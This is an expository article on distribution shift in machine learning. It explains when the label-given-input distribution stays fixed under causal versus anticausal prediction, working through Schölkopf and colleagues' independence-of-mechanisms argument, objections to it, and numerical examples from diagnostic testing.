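# Causal and anticausal prediction, and when the label-given-input distribution stays fixed

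## What it means for the label-given-input distribution to stay fixed

A predictor is a rule that takes recorded inputs, X, and returns a guess at a label, Y. The inputs might be a patient's vital signs, and the label whether the patient has sepsis. Its builders fit the rule to data from one population, the source, and its users apply it to another, the target, which may be a different hospital, a different country or the same hospital five years later. The two populations nearly always differ. Many methods for handling the difference assume that the distribution of the inputs may change between source and target, but that the distribution of the label for any given value of the inputs stays the same.

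Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues argued in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012) that this fixed-conditional assumption is reasonable when the inputs cause the label and doubtful when the label causes the inputs, even though the assumption itself doesn't mention causes. Their argument uses some probability and some terms from the theory of causal graphs.

### Two ways to factor a joint distribution

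The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the probability of every combination of input and label. It splits into a product in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(X) P(Y|X)

P(X,Y) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

The joint distribution P(X, Y) can be written as P(X)P(Y|X) or as P(Y)P(X|Y). In the first, P(X) is how common each input is and P(Y|X), the conditional, is how likely each label is once the input is known. In the second, P(Y) is how common each label is and P(X|Y) is how the inputs are distributed among cases with that label. Both equations hold for every joint distribution, so either can be used, whichever is more convenient. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (González, Moreo and Sebastiani, 2023) calls the first convenient for predicting effects from causes and the second for predicting causes from effects.

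Write P for the source and P′ for the target. Three kinds of change then have exact definitions:

- Covariate shift: P′(X) differs from P(X), while P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X). This is the fixed-conditional assumption together with a change in the inputs.
- Label shift: P′(Y) differs from P(Y), while P′(X|Y) = P(X|Y).
- Conditional shift: P′(Y|X) differs from P(Y|X), whether or not P(X) changes as well.

The names vary between papers. González and colleagues list seven alternatives to "prior probability shift", their term for label shift. Researchers who study data streams call covariate shift "virtual" drift and conditional shift "real" drift, as Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026) do in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives "conditional shift" a different meaning, a change in P(X|Y), and calls a change in P(Y|X) "concept shift".

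Label shift usually brings conditional shift, a change in P(Y|X), with it. González and colleagues concede that, at first glance, P(Y|X) should stay the same when the labels become more or less common, because what it means to belong to a class has not changed. But in general it does change. As an invented example, suppose that in both the source and the target, 80% of people with some disease cough and 10% of people without it cough. If 10% of people have the disease in the source and 30% in the target, then the share of coughing people who have it is 47% in the source and 77% in the target.

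The same example shows that knowing a joint distribution has changed is not enough to tell which of its factors changed. Under the second factorization, only the prevalence of the disease changed. Under the first, the share of people who cough rose from 17% to 31%, and the conditional changed as well. A single change can also be both covariate shift and label shift. González and colleagues describe positive cases spread evenly over one interval and negative cases spread evenly over another that does not touch it. Making positives more common changes P(X) and P(Y) but leaves both conditionals unchanged, since the input still determines the label.

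Someone who knew both joint distributions completely could tell which of P(X), P(Y), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) had changed, but not why. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) points out that P(Y|X) can change because the process producing the label changed, because an unrecorded influence on both input and label became more or less common, or because of how people entered the data set. These causes can look the same in the statistics, but they need different remedies.

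### What depends on the assumption

The standard correction for covariate shift is to reweight the source data so that its inputs resemble those of the target. To estimate a predictor's average error in the target from source records, each record (x, y) needs the weight

P′(x,y) / P(x,y) = [P′(x) / P(x)] × [P′(y|x) / P(y|x)].

If the conditional is fixed, the last ratio equals one. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (2017) builds this in by writing the same P(y|x) into both joint distributions. The remaining weight, P′(x)/P(x), requires inputs from the target but no labels, which analysts often lack. It also requires every input that occurs in the target to occur in the source. If the conditional is not fixed, the weight is wrong by the omitted ratio. In the coughing example, reweighting would raise the share of people who cough in the source data to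 the correct 31%, but would still treat 47% of them as ill, and would put the prevalence of the disease in the target at about 16% when it is 30%.

Reweighting can help even when P(Y|X) stays fixed, because a predictor fitted to source data may still need to change for the target. Schölkopf and colleagues note that prediction from finite data may favour simple functions that fit well where source inputs are common, and these functions may fit badly where target inputs are common.

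Butler and colleagues open with a fictional case in which reweighting fails. A sepsis model works at the hospital that developed it but fails at another. The investigators see that the inputs are distributed differently at the two hospitals and reweight, but performance barely improves. The hospitals use different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings at each, and the relation between readings and sepsis also differs. The remedy is to calibrate the instruments. An analyst could have anticipated this only by knowing how the readings were produced, and causal graphs can record such knowledge.

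### Causal graphs, structural models and interventions

Schölkopf and von Kügelgen (2022), in *From Statistical to Causal Learning*, define X as having a causal effect on Y if setting X to one value rather than another would change the distribution of Y. A causal graph has one node for each variable and an arrow for each direct effect, and the arrows form no loops. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it.

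A structural causal model adds a rule for producing each variable from its parents:

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

Here Uᵢ is noise, which represents everything the model leaves out. The sign := marks an assignment. The right-hand side produces the left, so you can't rearrange the equation to make a parent the output, as you could in ordinary algebra. The function and the noise together determine the distribution of an effect given its causes, P(effect | cause), which is called a mechanism. Researchers usually also assume that the noise terms are independent of one another, which rules out hidden common causes, meaning unrecorded variables that influence two or more of the recorded ones.

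An intervention, written do(X := x), replaces the rule for X by the constant x. This deletes every arrow into X and leaves all the other rules unchanged. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen use two genes to illustrate how intervention differs from passive observation. The activity of each gene correlates equally strongly with some trait, but gene A causes the trait, while gene B only shares a cause with it. Both genes are good predictors of the trait under passive observation, but only switching off gene A reduces it.

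A soft intervention changes the function that relates a variable to its parents, rather than forcing the variable to a constant. Barboza and colleagues interpret most kinds of drift as soft interventions, such as when a patient becomes resistant to a drug, so that dosage still affects the outcome but through a different function. Differences between a source and a target population can be described the same way, since the two share a graph but differ in one or more of its functions.

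### Reading independence off a graph

Two variables are independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. Three patterns of arrows determine which of these independences a causal graph implies.

- Chain, A → B → C. Rain wets a road and a wet road lengthens braking distances; once it is known how wet the road is, learning that it rained adds nothing about braking. Knowing B blocks the connection between A and C.
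- Fork, A ← B → C. Countries that eat more chocolate win more Nobel prizes per head, and a plausible reason is that wealth pays for both. If wealth were the whole explanation, the correlation would vanish among equally wealthy countries. Again, knowing B blocks the connection.
- Collider, A → B ← C. A flat battery and an empty tank each stop a car from starting. The two are unrelated among cars in general, but among cars that will not start, a full tank makes a flat battery more likely. The connection is blocked until B is known, and knowing B opens it.

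The general rule also covers longer paths, which can follow arrows in either direction. A set of known variables blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle variable is in the set, or a collider where neither the middle variable nor anything downstream of it is in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that set.

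The converse needs an extra assumption. An unblocked path normally produces dependence, but the effects along two paths can cancel exactly, leaving variables independent even though the graph connects them. The assumption that no such cancellations occur is called faithfulness.

### The domain variable

To apply this rule to a change of population, we add a domain variable D, which identifies the population a data point comes from. An arrow from D into a variable means that the variable's mechanism differs between populations. Butler and colleagues draw D as a square because it labels settings and they give it no probability distribution. Independence from D therefore means that a distribution is the same in every population.

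The fixed-conditional assumption is that Y is independent of D given X, which means that P(Y | X, D = source) = P(Y | X, D = target) for inputs that occur in both populations. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding test on the graph. If X blocks every path between D and Y, the conditional is the same in both populations. Under faithfulness, the converse also holds.

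An example from Butler and colleagues shows the test at work. Smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and lung cancer causes weight loss. Suppose that a health service widens its screening criteria, so that it finds some cancers earlier, before patients have lost much weight. Butler and colleagues represent this by one arrow from D, the screening policy, into weight loss:

smoking → lung cancer → weight loss ← D

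When smoking is the only input and lung cancer is the label, the path from D to the label is D → weight loss ← lung cancer. Weight loss is a collider on this path, and because we have not conditioned on it, the path is blocked and P(lung cancer | smoking) stays fixed. If weight loss is the input instead, conditioning on it opens the path, and P(lung cancer | weight loss) can differ between the old policy and the new one. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends on the choice of inputs, even for the same label and pair of populations.

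This result depends on the graph being right. Butler and colleagues take the label to be the diagnosis of lung cancer, and wider screening would presumably also change who receives a diagnosis, including among people with the same smoking history. That would require a second arrow, from D straight into the label, and no choice of inputs can block a direct arrow. Source data cannot show which graph is right. Kostin and colleagues state that no amount of source data alone can determine whether a conditional will be the same in the target, so the analyst needs outside knowledge of the causal structure and of where the populations differ, or data from the target.

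### Causal and anticausal prediction

Causal prediction means predicting an effect Y from its causes X. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of splicing. When a cell reads a gene, it first copies the DNA into RNA, then cuts some stretches out of the copy and joins the rest. The task is to predict the pattern of cuts from the DNA sequence. The sequence is the cause and the pattern is the effect, so the conditional P(Y|X) that the predictor has to learn is the causal mechanism itself.

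Anticausal prediction is predicting a cause from its effects, so the label Y causes the input X. Schölkopf and colleagues remark that this direction may seem unnatural but is ubiquitous in machine learning. Their example is recognising a handwritten digit. A person intends to write a 7, and the intention causes a hand movement that leaves an image. The label is the intended digit and the input is the image. The causal mechanism is P(X|Y), but the predictor has to learn P(Y|X), which goes from effect to cause.

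Some prediction tasks fit neither definition. For example, chocolate consumption predicts Nobel prizes through a common cause. Schölkopf and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that there are no hidden common causes. Even when one of the definitions applies, people sometimes overlook the causal direction. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when one believes that the input causes the label. Yet its example is a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do the same with cartoons, where, by the reasoning about digits, the animal depicted causes the picture.

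In the splicing task, Schölkopf and colleagues expect the label-given-input distribution to carry over from one species to another even though the sequences differ, because they assume that evolution has kept the basic splicing mechanism stable. They treat this assumption as an instance of a general postulate, the independence of mechanism and input.

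## Why the conditional is expected to stay fixed when causes predict effects

The argument for causal prediction has three premises:

- X causes Y, and no hidden common cause influences both.
- The mechanism P(Y|X) and the input distribution P(X) are independent of each other.
- The change between source and target is a change in the inputs.

Schölkopf and colleagues conclude from these premises that P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X). In the splicing task, a predictor that has learned how sequences lead to cuts in one species should therefore make correct predictions for the same sequence in another.

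Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, made an earlier version of this argument by matching each common kind of shift to a causal model of how the data arose. If the data were generated by drawing x from P(x) and then y from P(y|x), a change in P(x) does not affect a model of y given x. If the data were generated in some other way, an intervention on the true process will usually change P(y|x) too. Storkey also warns that a model of P(y|x) can do very well in a static environment whatever the causal structure, so its performance there does not show how well it will do after a shift.

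Storkey makes the fixed conditional part of the definition of covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues instead try to derive it. They start from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs, observe that P′(X) differs from P(X), and argue that there is "no reason to assume" that this change brings a change in P(Y|X). An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Learning via Cause-Effect Models* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2011), lists "Assumption: none" for this task, meaning none beyond the independence postulate and the absence of hidden common causes. The argument therefore depends mainly on the postulate, which researchers have given several meanings that do not all support the same conclusion.

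The word "mechanism" covers both the function and the noise, which represents unrecorded influences on the label. Even if the function is a law of nature and never changes, P(Y|X) can still change because the distribution of the noise does.

### Mechanism and input share no information

Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, state the postulate most exactly. They describe a source that emits values of X according to P(X) and a machine that turns each value into a Y according to P(Y|X). If the source and the machine are similar in design, something other than the values passing from one to the other must explain the similarity. Without such a link, the two designs should have nothing in common.

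To measure what two designs have in common, Janzing and Schölkopf use Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(s) of an object s is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. Their postulate for a cause X and an effect Y is

K(P(X,Y)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)),

where the equality holds up to a constant that does not depend on the distributions. The right-hand side is the length of two separate descriptions, one of the source and one of the machine. If the two shared some feature, a programmer could describe that feature once and use it twice, and the left-hand side would be shorter. The saving is the algorithmic mutual information,

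I(P(X) : P(Y|X)) = K(P(X)) + K(P(Y|X)) − K(P(X), P(Y|X)),

and the postulate sets it to zero, again up to a constant.

One of their examples shows how the two directions differ. Let X be a switch that is equally often at +1 and −1, and let Y be a measurement that follows a bell curve of width σ, centred at μ + λ for one setting and at μ − λ for the other. In the causal direction P(X) is a fair coin, which takes almost nothing to describe, and P(Y|X) takes the three numbers μ, λ and σ. Nothing is in common. In the other direction P(Y) is a curve with two humps, which also takes μ, λ and σ, and P(X|Y) is an S-shaped curve:

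P(X = 1 | y) = ½ [1 + tanh(λ(y − μ)/σ²)]

This curve depends on μ and λ/σ², and a description of P(Y) already gives both, so the two factors share K(μ) + K(λ/σ²) of information. If someone chose the S-curve's position and slope without regard to the humps in P(Y), the joint distribution would no longer consist of two bell curves, and describing it would take six numbers instead of three. Janzing and Schölkopf conclude that Y did not cause X, because that would require an unexplained match between P(Y) and the S-curve.

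Researchers cannot apply this definition directly because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable, as *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) notes, so they approximate it by compressing data. *Justifying additive-noise-model based causal discovery via algorithmic information theory* (2009) reports a further objection that the postulate is hard to give empirical content because nobody ever knows a joint distribution completely. Janzing and Schölkopf are themselves somewhat uneasy about the complexity of "the true distribution". A coin's probability of heads might be an uncomputable number, which would make the coin infinitely complex by the definition, although there is nothing complicated about it. They therefore suggest describing probabilities only to some fixed accuracy.

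The postulate also does not follow from anything more basic. A description of one object, followed by a description of a second given the first, is about as long in either order. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains that the algorithmic version of the ordinary rules for causal graphs therefore cannot tell X → Y from Y → X, so Janzing and Schölkopf had to add the independence of the two factors as a separate assumption about the world. Schölkopf and colleagues could test one consequence of this assumption, that extra unlabelled inputs should not help in learning P(Y|X).

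The more serious limitation for transfer is that the formula describes a single population, with one P(X), one P(Y|X) and no P′.

### Mechanism and input can change separately

*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (2021) splits the independence of mechanisms into two claims: knowing one mechanism gives no information about another, and changing one mechanism does not change another. Its example uses the altitude and average annual temperature of weather stations. Stations in Austria and Switzerland have different altitudes, so the joint distributions of altitude and temperature differ. But altitude lowers temperature through the same physical process in both countries, so P(temperature | altitude) should be the same or nearly the same.

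Either claim can hold without the other. Suppose one engineer builds both the source and the machine to the same unusual specification. The designs share a great deal of information, yet a technician can replace the source without changing the machine. Two appliances of unrelated design that run off one power supply share no information, but both slow down when the voltage drops. Only the claim about influence bears directly on a change of population.

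*Phenomenological Causality* (2022) uses a toy to illustrate how a single action can change P(X) or P(Y|X) without changing the other. A child places a ball somewhere on a sloping track, and two light barriers at the bottom measure its speed. The starting position is the cause, X, and the speed is the effect, Y. An older child tends to choose higher positions, which changes P(X) but not P(Y|X). Mounting the light barriers further along, where the ball has already lost some speed, changes P(Y|X) but not P(X).

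Economists used this idea long before machine learning researchers did. *Causality for Machine Learning* (Schölkopf, 2019) traces it to Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed in 1944 that changing one equation of a structural model leaves the others unchanged. Economists call a relation autonomous if it survives changes elsewhere in the system, and a 1948 text by Ragnar Frisch and others treats whether a relation is autonomous as the most basic question about it. Herbert Simon used a similar criterion to identify causal order, taking the true order to be the one that stays invariant under the right sort of intervention.

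Exogeneity is closely related to autonomy. In the version that Schölkopf and colleagues cite, a cause X of Y is exogenous if P(Y|X) stays the same when the process that generates X changes. Assuming that X is exogenous in this sense comes close to assuming the conclusion, because if only that process has changed, the conditional is fixed by definition. Autonomy similarly implies that the mechanism would survive a change in the inputs, but it doesn't rule out a change to the mechanism as well.

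### The causal de Finetti theorem

*Causal de Finetti* (Guo, Tóth and colleagues, 2022) expresses independent mechanisms in ordinary probability, without Kolmogorov complexity. It starts with exchangeable data, meaning a sequence of records whose joint probability stays the same when the order is shuffled. Tosses of a coin with an unknown bias are exchangeable but not independent, because a run of heads is evidence about the bias and so makes another head more likely. By Bruno de Finetti's classical theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of binary variables behaves as if a hidden parameter, such as the coin's bias, were drawn once and each record were then produced independently given that parameter.

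The causal version concerns pairs (X₁,Y₁), (X₂,Y₂) and so on. It needs the sequence of pairs to be infinite and exchangeable, and for every n it needs one further condition:

Y₁, …, Yₙ are independent of Xₙ₊₁ given X₁, …, Xₙ.

Guo and colleagues explain the condition with hospital patients whose symptoms cause a doctor's diagnosis. Once we know a patient's own symptom, learning another patient's symptom does not help us predict the first patient's diagnosis. Under these conditions there are two hidden parameters, θ and ψ, such that

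P(x₁,y₁, …, x_N,y_N) = ∫∫ ∏ₙ p(yₙ|xₙ,ψ) p(xₙ|θ) dμ(θ) dν(ψ).

In the hospital example, θ sets how common each symptom is, and ψ sets how doctors get from a symptom to a diagnosis. θ has the probability measure μ, and ψ has ν. The formula multiplies the two measures, which makes θ and ψ statistically independent. Guo and colleagues state the theorem for binary variables and extend it to variables with any finite number of categories. They expect it to hold for continuous variables too, but do not prove it.

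This improves on the earlier statements because it derives independent parameters from conditions on observable data. If each hospital is one draw of θ and one draw of ψ, unlabelled records from a new hospital reveal its θ and, by the theorem, carry no information about its ψ. But the theorem does not imply that the new hospital's ψ equals the old one's. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) describes multi-population data in the same way, with populations that share a causal graph and values of θ and ψ that set the particular mechanisms in each. If ν spreads its probability smoothly over a range of values, two hospitals will almost surely have different values of ψ, and P(Y|X) will differ between them. The fixed-conditional assumption corresponds to the special case in which ν puts all its weight on a single value. Covariate shift is variation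 in the cause alone, which *Identifiable Exchangeable Mechanisms for Causal Structure and Representation Learning* (2024) accordingly treats separately from variation in the mechanism.

### Independent change and no change

So the independence postulate, in its best formal version, implies only that the mechanism and the input change independently. Both may still change, but the argument for causal prediction requires the mechanism to stay fixed.

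A little probability shows how far independence gets us. Imagine many pairs of source and target populations. Suppose that the inputs differ in 90% of the pairs, the mechanism differs in 40%, and the two kinds of difference are independent. Among the pairs whose inputs differ, the mechanism still differs in 40%. In general,

P(mechanism changed | inputs changed) = P(mechanism changed).

Schölkopf and colleagues say that seeing the inputs change is no reason to think it more likely that the mechanism changed. It is also no reason to think it less likely. If mechanisms of the relevant kind often differ between populations, the conclusion that P′(Y|X) = P(Y|X) will often be false, even though every part of the postulate is true.

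The premise that the change is "a change in the inputs" is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that the inputs changed or that only the inputs changed. Unlabeled target inputs can establish only the first, but the conclusion follows from the second. Storkey's definition avoids the ambiguity by stipulating that only the inputs changed, but someone must then find out whether a given pair of populations meets the definition.

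The 2012 argument moves from one reading to the other by relying on a default assumption. The paper says that it offers insight and connections and proves no theorems. *Phenomenological Causality* states the default more carefully, saying that a change in P(X) provides no information about how P(Y|X) changed, so "in absence of any further evidence" it will often be reasonable to assume that P(Y|X) stayed the same. That seems right, but analysts rarely lack further evidence. They usually know that the target is a hospital with different equipment, a country with different laws, or the same firm after a reorganisation, and each of these facts is evidence about the mechanism.

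The weather stations also show how a missing cause can change the conditional. Quito, near the equator, lies at about 2,800 metres and is mild all year, while an Alpine station at that height averages below freezing. Altitude causes temperature in both places, but P(temperature | altitude) is very different because latitude also affects temperature. The default of assuming a fixed conditional was safe for Austria and Switzerland because they were known to lie at nearly the same latitude.

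### Sparse mechanism shift

Mechanisms that change independently could still all change, so expecting one to stay fixed requires a claim about how often mechanisms change. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* offers one, the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis. The joint distribution of many variables can be written as a product of mechanisms, one for each variable given its direct causes. According to the hypothesis, small changes in the distribution tend to show up in a few of these factors, and "should usually not affect all factors simultaneously".

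With only two variables, the hypothesis applies to the factors P(X) and P(Y|X). If they do not both change, and we can see that P(X) has changed, then P(Y|X) has stayed fixed. But the hypothesis covers only small changes and describes what usually happens, so we can conclude only that P(Y|X) tends to stay fixed when the change is small. A move to another country may not be a small change.

The protection also weakens as the number of variables grows. Sparsity limits how many mechanisms change, but the user of a predictor cares whether the label's mechanism is one of them. Suppose that nine recorded inputs and one label each have their own mechanism, and that two of the ten mechanisms change, with every pair equally likely. At least one of the two must belong to an input, so the analyst always sees the inputs change. Although this shift is sparse, the label's mechanism changes in 20% of cases.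 If five mechanisms change, the label's is among them in 50% of cases, and the hypothesis is still satisfied because the other five did not change.

*A Meta-Transfer Objective for Learning to Disentangle Causal Mechanisms* (2019) argues for expecting sparsity because agents in the real world can usually change only one or a very few high-level variables at a time. *Phenomenological Causality* assumes something similar, that an elementary action, such as swapping the child at the ball track or moving the light barriers, changes at most one mechanism. This is a good reason to expect sparsity when a single known action separates source from target, for example when one clinic starts accepting younger patients. It is a much weaker reason when the source and target are two clinics with separate histories, since each has had years of purchases, hires and new protocols, and each of those actions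 could have changed a mechanism.

Most work that uses the hypothesis assumes it without measuring whether it holds. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) starts from the known result that learning is impossible if distributions can change arbitrarily, so some restriction is necessary. Its method scores candidate causal graphs by how few mechanisms change between populations, and finds the true graph with high probability if the hypothesis holds. *Discrete Causal Representations from Heterogeneous Domains* (2026) builds sparsity into a statistical model of social surveys. Each mechanism has its own probability of shifting in a new population, and the prior for that probability has mean α/(α + β), with α and β chosen to make the mean small. That mean is the expected value of the probability that was set to 40% in the invented example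 above. A researcher who sets it low states the missing premise openly, which is an improvement, but does not show that the premise is true. The changes may not even be independent, since in replications of experiments the size of the shift in the inputs helps to predict the size of the shift in the conditional.

### Objections to the premises, and replies

*The recorded input may not be the cause.* A monitor displays a reading, but the quantity it measures is what affects the patient. *Phenomenological Causality* points out that if the reading is an exact copy of the quantity, passive observation cannot show whether the reading causes the label or merely shares a cause with it. The difference matters only when something changes the reading without changing the quantity, such as a calibration fault. An accurate instrument makes the distinction harmless, so the first premise also requires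 instruments to be equally accurate in source and target.

*Rules differ from place to place.* Suppose we want to predict from a person's monthly income whether they qualify for a benefit. Income is a cause of eligibility, and we can assume there is no hidden common cause. The income limit is $1,500 a month in one state and $2,000 in the next, so a person with $1,800 is ineligible in the first and eligible in the second. For that input, the conditional moves from 0 to 1. The legislators may have set the limits without looking at local incomes, in which case the mechanism and the input are independent, but that independence doesn't keep the conditional fixed across states. Laws, fees, clinical guidelines and grading standards all supply simple counterexamples of this kind.

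A defender can answer that the analyst left out a cause, the income limit. With the limit included as an input, P(eligible | income, limit) is the same in every state. This works because the rule is written down and simple, so a predictor that uses income minus the limit will work even in a state whose limit never occurred in the source data. When the rule is a doctor's habit or a committee's preferences, nobody can record it as a number, and adding "state" or "hospital" as an input does not help with one that is missing from the source data.

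*People respond to policy.* Robert Lucas raised this objection to economic forecasting in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. Forecasters estimated relations between quantities such as income and spending, then used them to predict the effects of a new policy. But people choose how much to spend partly by what they expect to earn later, and policy changes what they expect. A household may save most of a one-off tax rebate but spend most of a permanent tax cut of the same size. Spending given current income therefore depends on the process that generates income. The independence premise itself is false here, because the mechanism changed in response to the change in the inputs.

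*Phenomenological Causality* gives an example that doesn't involve forecasting, in which two policies reduce the traffic on one road. A strict speed limit sends drivers onto other roads, while new public transport does not. Even if both policies changed the distribution of traffic on the first road in exactly the same way, the traffic on neighbouring roads would differ. The effect of the first road's traffic on neighbouring roads therefore depends on how the first road's traffic was changed.

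Economists usually reply to Lucas by looking for a deeper mechanism. They model what households want and expect, hoping that the distribution of spending given both income and expectations will stay the same when policy changes. Expectations are then another missing input. This preserves the postulate but applies it to variables that data sets seldom contain. For a predictor that has only current income, the conditional still changes.

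The postulate can fail when a mechanism was designed or evolved to suit its inputs. Schölkopf's example of an extreme violation is a virtual-reality headset. The position of a viewer's head is ordinarily independent of the scene in front of it, but the headset tracks the head and redraws the picture to match, creating the illusion of a scene that does not exist. Engineers also tune machines to the materials they will process, and natural selection fits organisms to their surroundings. In all these cases the mechanism carries information about its usual inputs, which the algorithmic form of the postulate rules out.

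This objection weakens the claim about information more than the claim about influence. If a manufacturer tunes a camera's colours for daylight, the camera's settings carry information about daylight. But those settings do not change when the owner takes the camera indoors, so the relation between the incoming light and the picture stays the same. A camera with automatic white balance does change its settings, within a second or so. Whether a designed mechanism has a fixed conditional therefore depends on whether it can adapt in the time between source and target.

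The molecules that cut RNA and the sequences they recognise have evolved together, so a species' splicing machinery is not strictly independent of its DNA. But evolved mechanisms change slowly. Two closely related species have had little time for their machinery to diverge, so the assumption that it is stable looks safe for them, but applying that assumption to a yeast and a mammal requires separate evidence.

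## Why the conditional usually changes when effects predict causes

In causal prediction without hidden common causes, the conditional changes only if the mechanism changes. In anticausal prediction, it depends on two things: the mechanism P(X|Y) and the distribution of the cause, P(Y). Bayes' rule shows how:

P(y|x) = P(x|y) P(y) / P(x)

The denominator P(x) is the sum of P(x|y) P(y) over all labels. A change in the label frequencies P(y) therefore normally changes the conditional P(y|x), even if the causes produce their effects exactly as before.

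Suppose that the change is a pure label shift, so that P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. Writing Bayes' rule for the target and dividing it by Bayes' rule for the source gives

P′(y|x) / P(y|x) = [P′(y) / P(y)] × [P(x) / P′(x)].

With two labels, 1 for ill and 0 for healthy, we can divide this equation for label 1 by the same equation for label 0. The terms that involve only x cancel, which leaves

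P′(1|x) / P′(0|x) = [P(1|x) / P(0|x)] × [P′(1) / P′(0)] / [P(1) / P(0)].

The ratio on the left is the posterior odds, the probability of illness divided by the probability of health once the input is known. The prior odds are the same ratio before the input is known. Multiplying the old posterior odds by the ratio of the new prior odds to the old ones therefore gives the posterior odds in the target. The multiplier is the same for every input. Doctors use a version of this rule. They multiply the odds before a test by the test's likelihood ratio to get the odds after it, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) describe in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. The likelihood ratio is P(x|1)/P(x|0), which does not change under label shift.

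The distribution of the inputs changes too. With two labels,

P′(x) − P(x) = [P′(1) − P(1)] × [P(x|1) − P(x|0)],

which is zero for every x only if ill and healthy people have identical inputs, in which case nobody could predict the label anyway. With three or more labels, the inputs can hide the change. Suppose that patients with condition C look, as a group, like an even mixture of patients with A and patients with B. If A and B each become five percentage points rarer and C becomes ten points more common, P(X) stays exactly the same while P(Y|X) changes. *When Invariant Representation Learning Meets Label Shift* (2024) rules this out for classes whose input distributions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

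### A worked example

A disease causes a positive test with probability 0.9, and healthy people test positive with probability 0.1. In the source, 10% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 90 are ill and test positive, and 90 are healthy and test positive. So 18% test positive, and half of those are ill. In the target, 50% of people have the disease. Of 1,000 people, 450 are ill and test positive, and 50 are healthy and test positive. So 50% test positive, and 90% of those are ill.

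The odds formula gives the same answer. The prior odds rise from 1:9 to 1:1, so the multiplier is 9, and the posterior odds after a positive test rise from 1:1 to 9:1. After a negative test they rise from 1:81 to 1:9, so the probability of illness rises from about 1% to 10%.

An analyst who assumed covariate shift would instead reweight the source records by P′(X)/P(X). The weight would be 0.50/0.18, or about 2.78, for a positive test and 0.50/0.82, or about 0.61, for a negative one.

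| Per 1,000 people | Source | Source reweighted by P′(X)/P(X) | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill, positive | 90 | 250 | 450 |
| Healthy, positive | 90 | 250 | 50 |
| Ill, negative | 10 | 6 | 50 |
| Healthy, negative | 810 | 494 | 450 |
| Share of positives who are ill | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Share of everyone who is ill | 10% | 26% | 50% |

The reweighted records have the right number of positive tests, but the estimated probability that a person who tests positive is ill is still one half, because every positive record gets the same weight whether the person is ill or healthy. Weights that depended on the label, 5 for the ill and 5/9 for the healthy, would have reproduced the target column.

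A classifier's reported quality can also change even when its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), which covers 30 medical image classification tasks, gives an example in which sensitivity stays at 80% and specificity at 90% while the share of malignant images falls from a half to a tenth. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guesses, falls from 0.70 to 0.56. The classifier's probabilities and the threshold for calling an image malignant also need adjusting after such a shift.

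Schölkopf and colleagues give a continuous example in which X = Y + noise, with Y and the noise independent and each spread uniformly over an interval. The average effect for a given cause, E(X|Y), is a straight line, but the average cause for a given effect, E(Y|X), is bent, and its shape depends on P(Y).

The bends in E(Y|X) come from the limits on Y, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose Y is uniform between 0 and 10 and the noise is uniform between −1 and 1. If X is 5, Y is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 6, so its average is 5. In the middle of the range, E(Y|X) is just X. But if X is 10.5, Y must lie between 9.5 and 10, so its average is 9.75. The line has slope 1 in the middle and slope ½ within one unit of each limit of Y. Now suppose that in the target Y only goes up to 5. An X of 5 then implies a Y between 4 and 5, with an average of 4.5 instead of 5, although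 the relation X = Y + noise has not changed. If the intervals for Y and the noise have the same width, the bends disappear and E(Y|X) is a straight line of slope ½, but that line still depends on P(Y).

Schölkopf and colleagues conclude that in anticausal problems it is generally better to model P(X|Y) first and then compute P(Y|X) with Bayes' rule. That way, only the part that has changed needs replacing.

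### When the mechanism changes

A change in P(X|Y) can also change P(Y|X), even if each label stays as common as before. Suppose that prevalence stays at 10% but a cheaper version of the test gives false positives to 20% of healthy people. Then 90 ill people and 180 healthy people in every 1,000 test positive, and the probability of illness after a positive test falls from one half to one third. The same can happen with handwriting. Many Europeans write a 1 with a long upstroke, which an American reader may take for a 7. If a digit recogniser is trained in Ohio and used in Munich, some of the shapes it learned to read as 7s will be 1s, even if both digits are as common in Munich as in Ohio.

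González and colleagues classify a damaged sensor, or a camera under new lighting, as covariate shift, with P(Y) and P(Y|X) both unchanged. That seems wrong as a general rule. If a thermometer starts to read half a degree too high, a reading of 38.0 comes from a patient whose temperature is 37.5, so P(infection | reading) falls. For the conditional to stay fixed, the damage would have to change the frequency of each reading by the same factor in infected and uninfected patients.

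P(Y) and P(X|Y) may also change together. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises treating sensitivity and specificity as inherently stable, though it acknowledges that they can vary with prevalence in practice. For a yes-or-no test, these two numbers give P(X|Y), so this advice assumes label shift. Usher-Smith and colleagues call the variation the spectrum effect and argue that the conditions for stability rarely hold.

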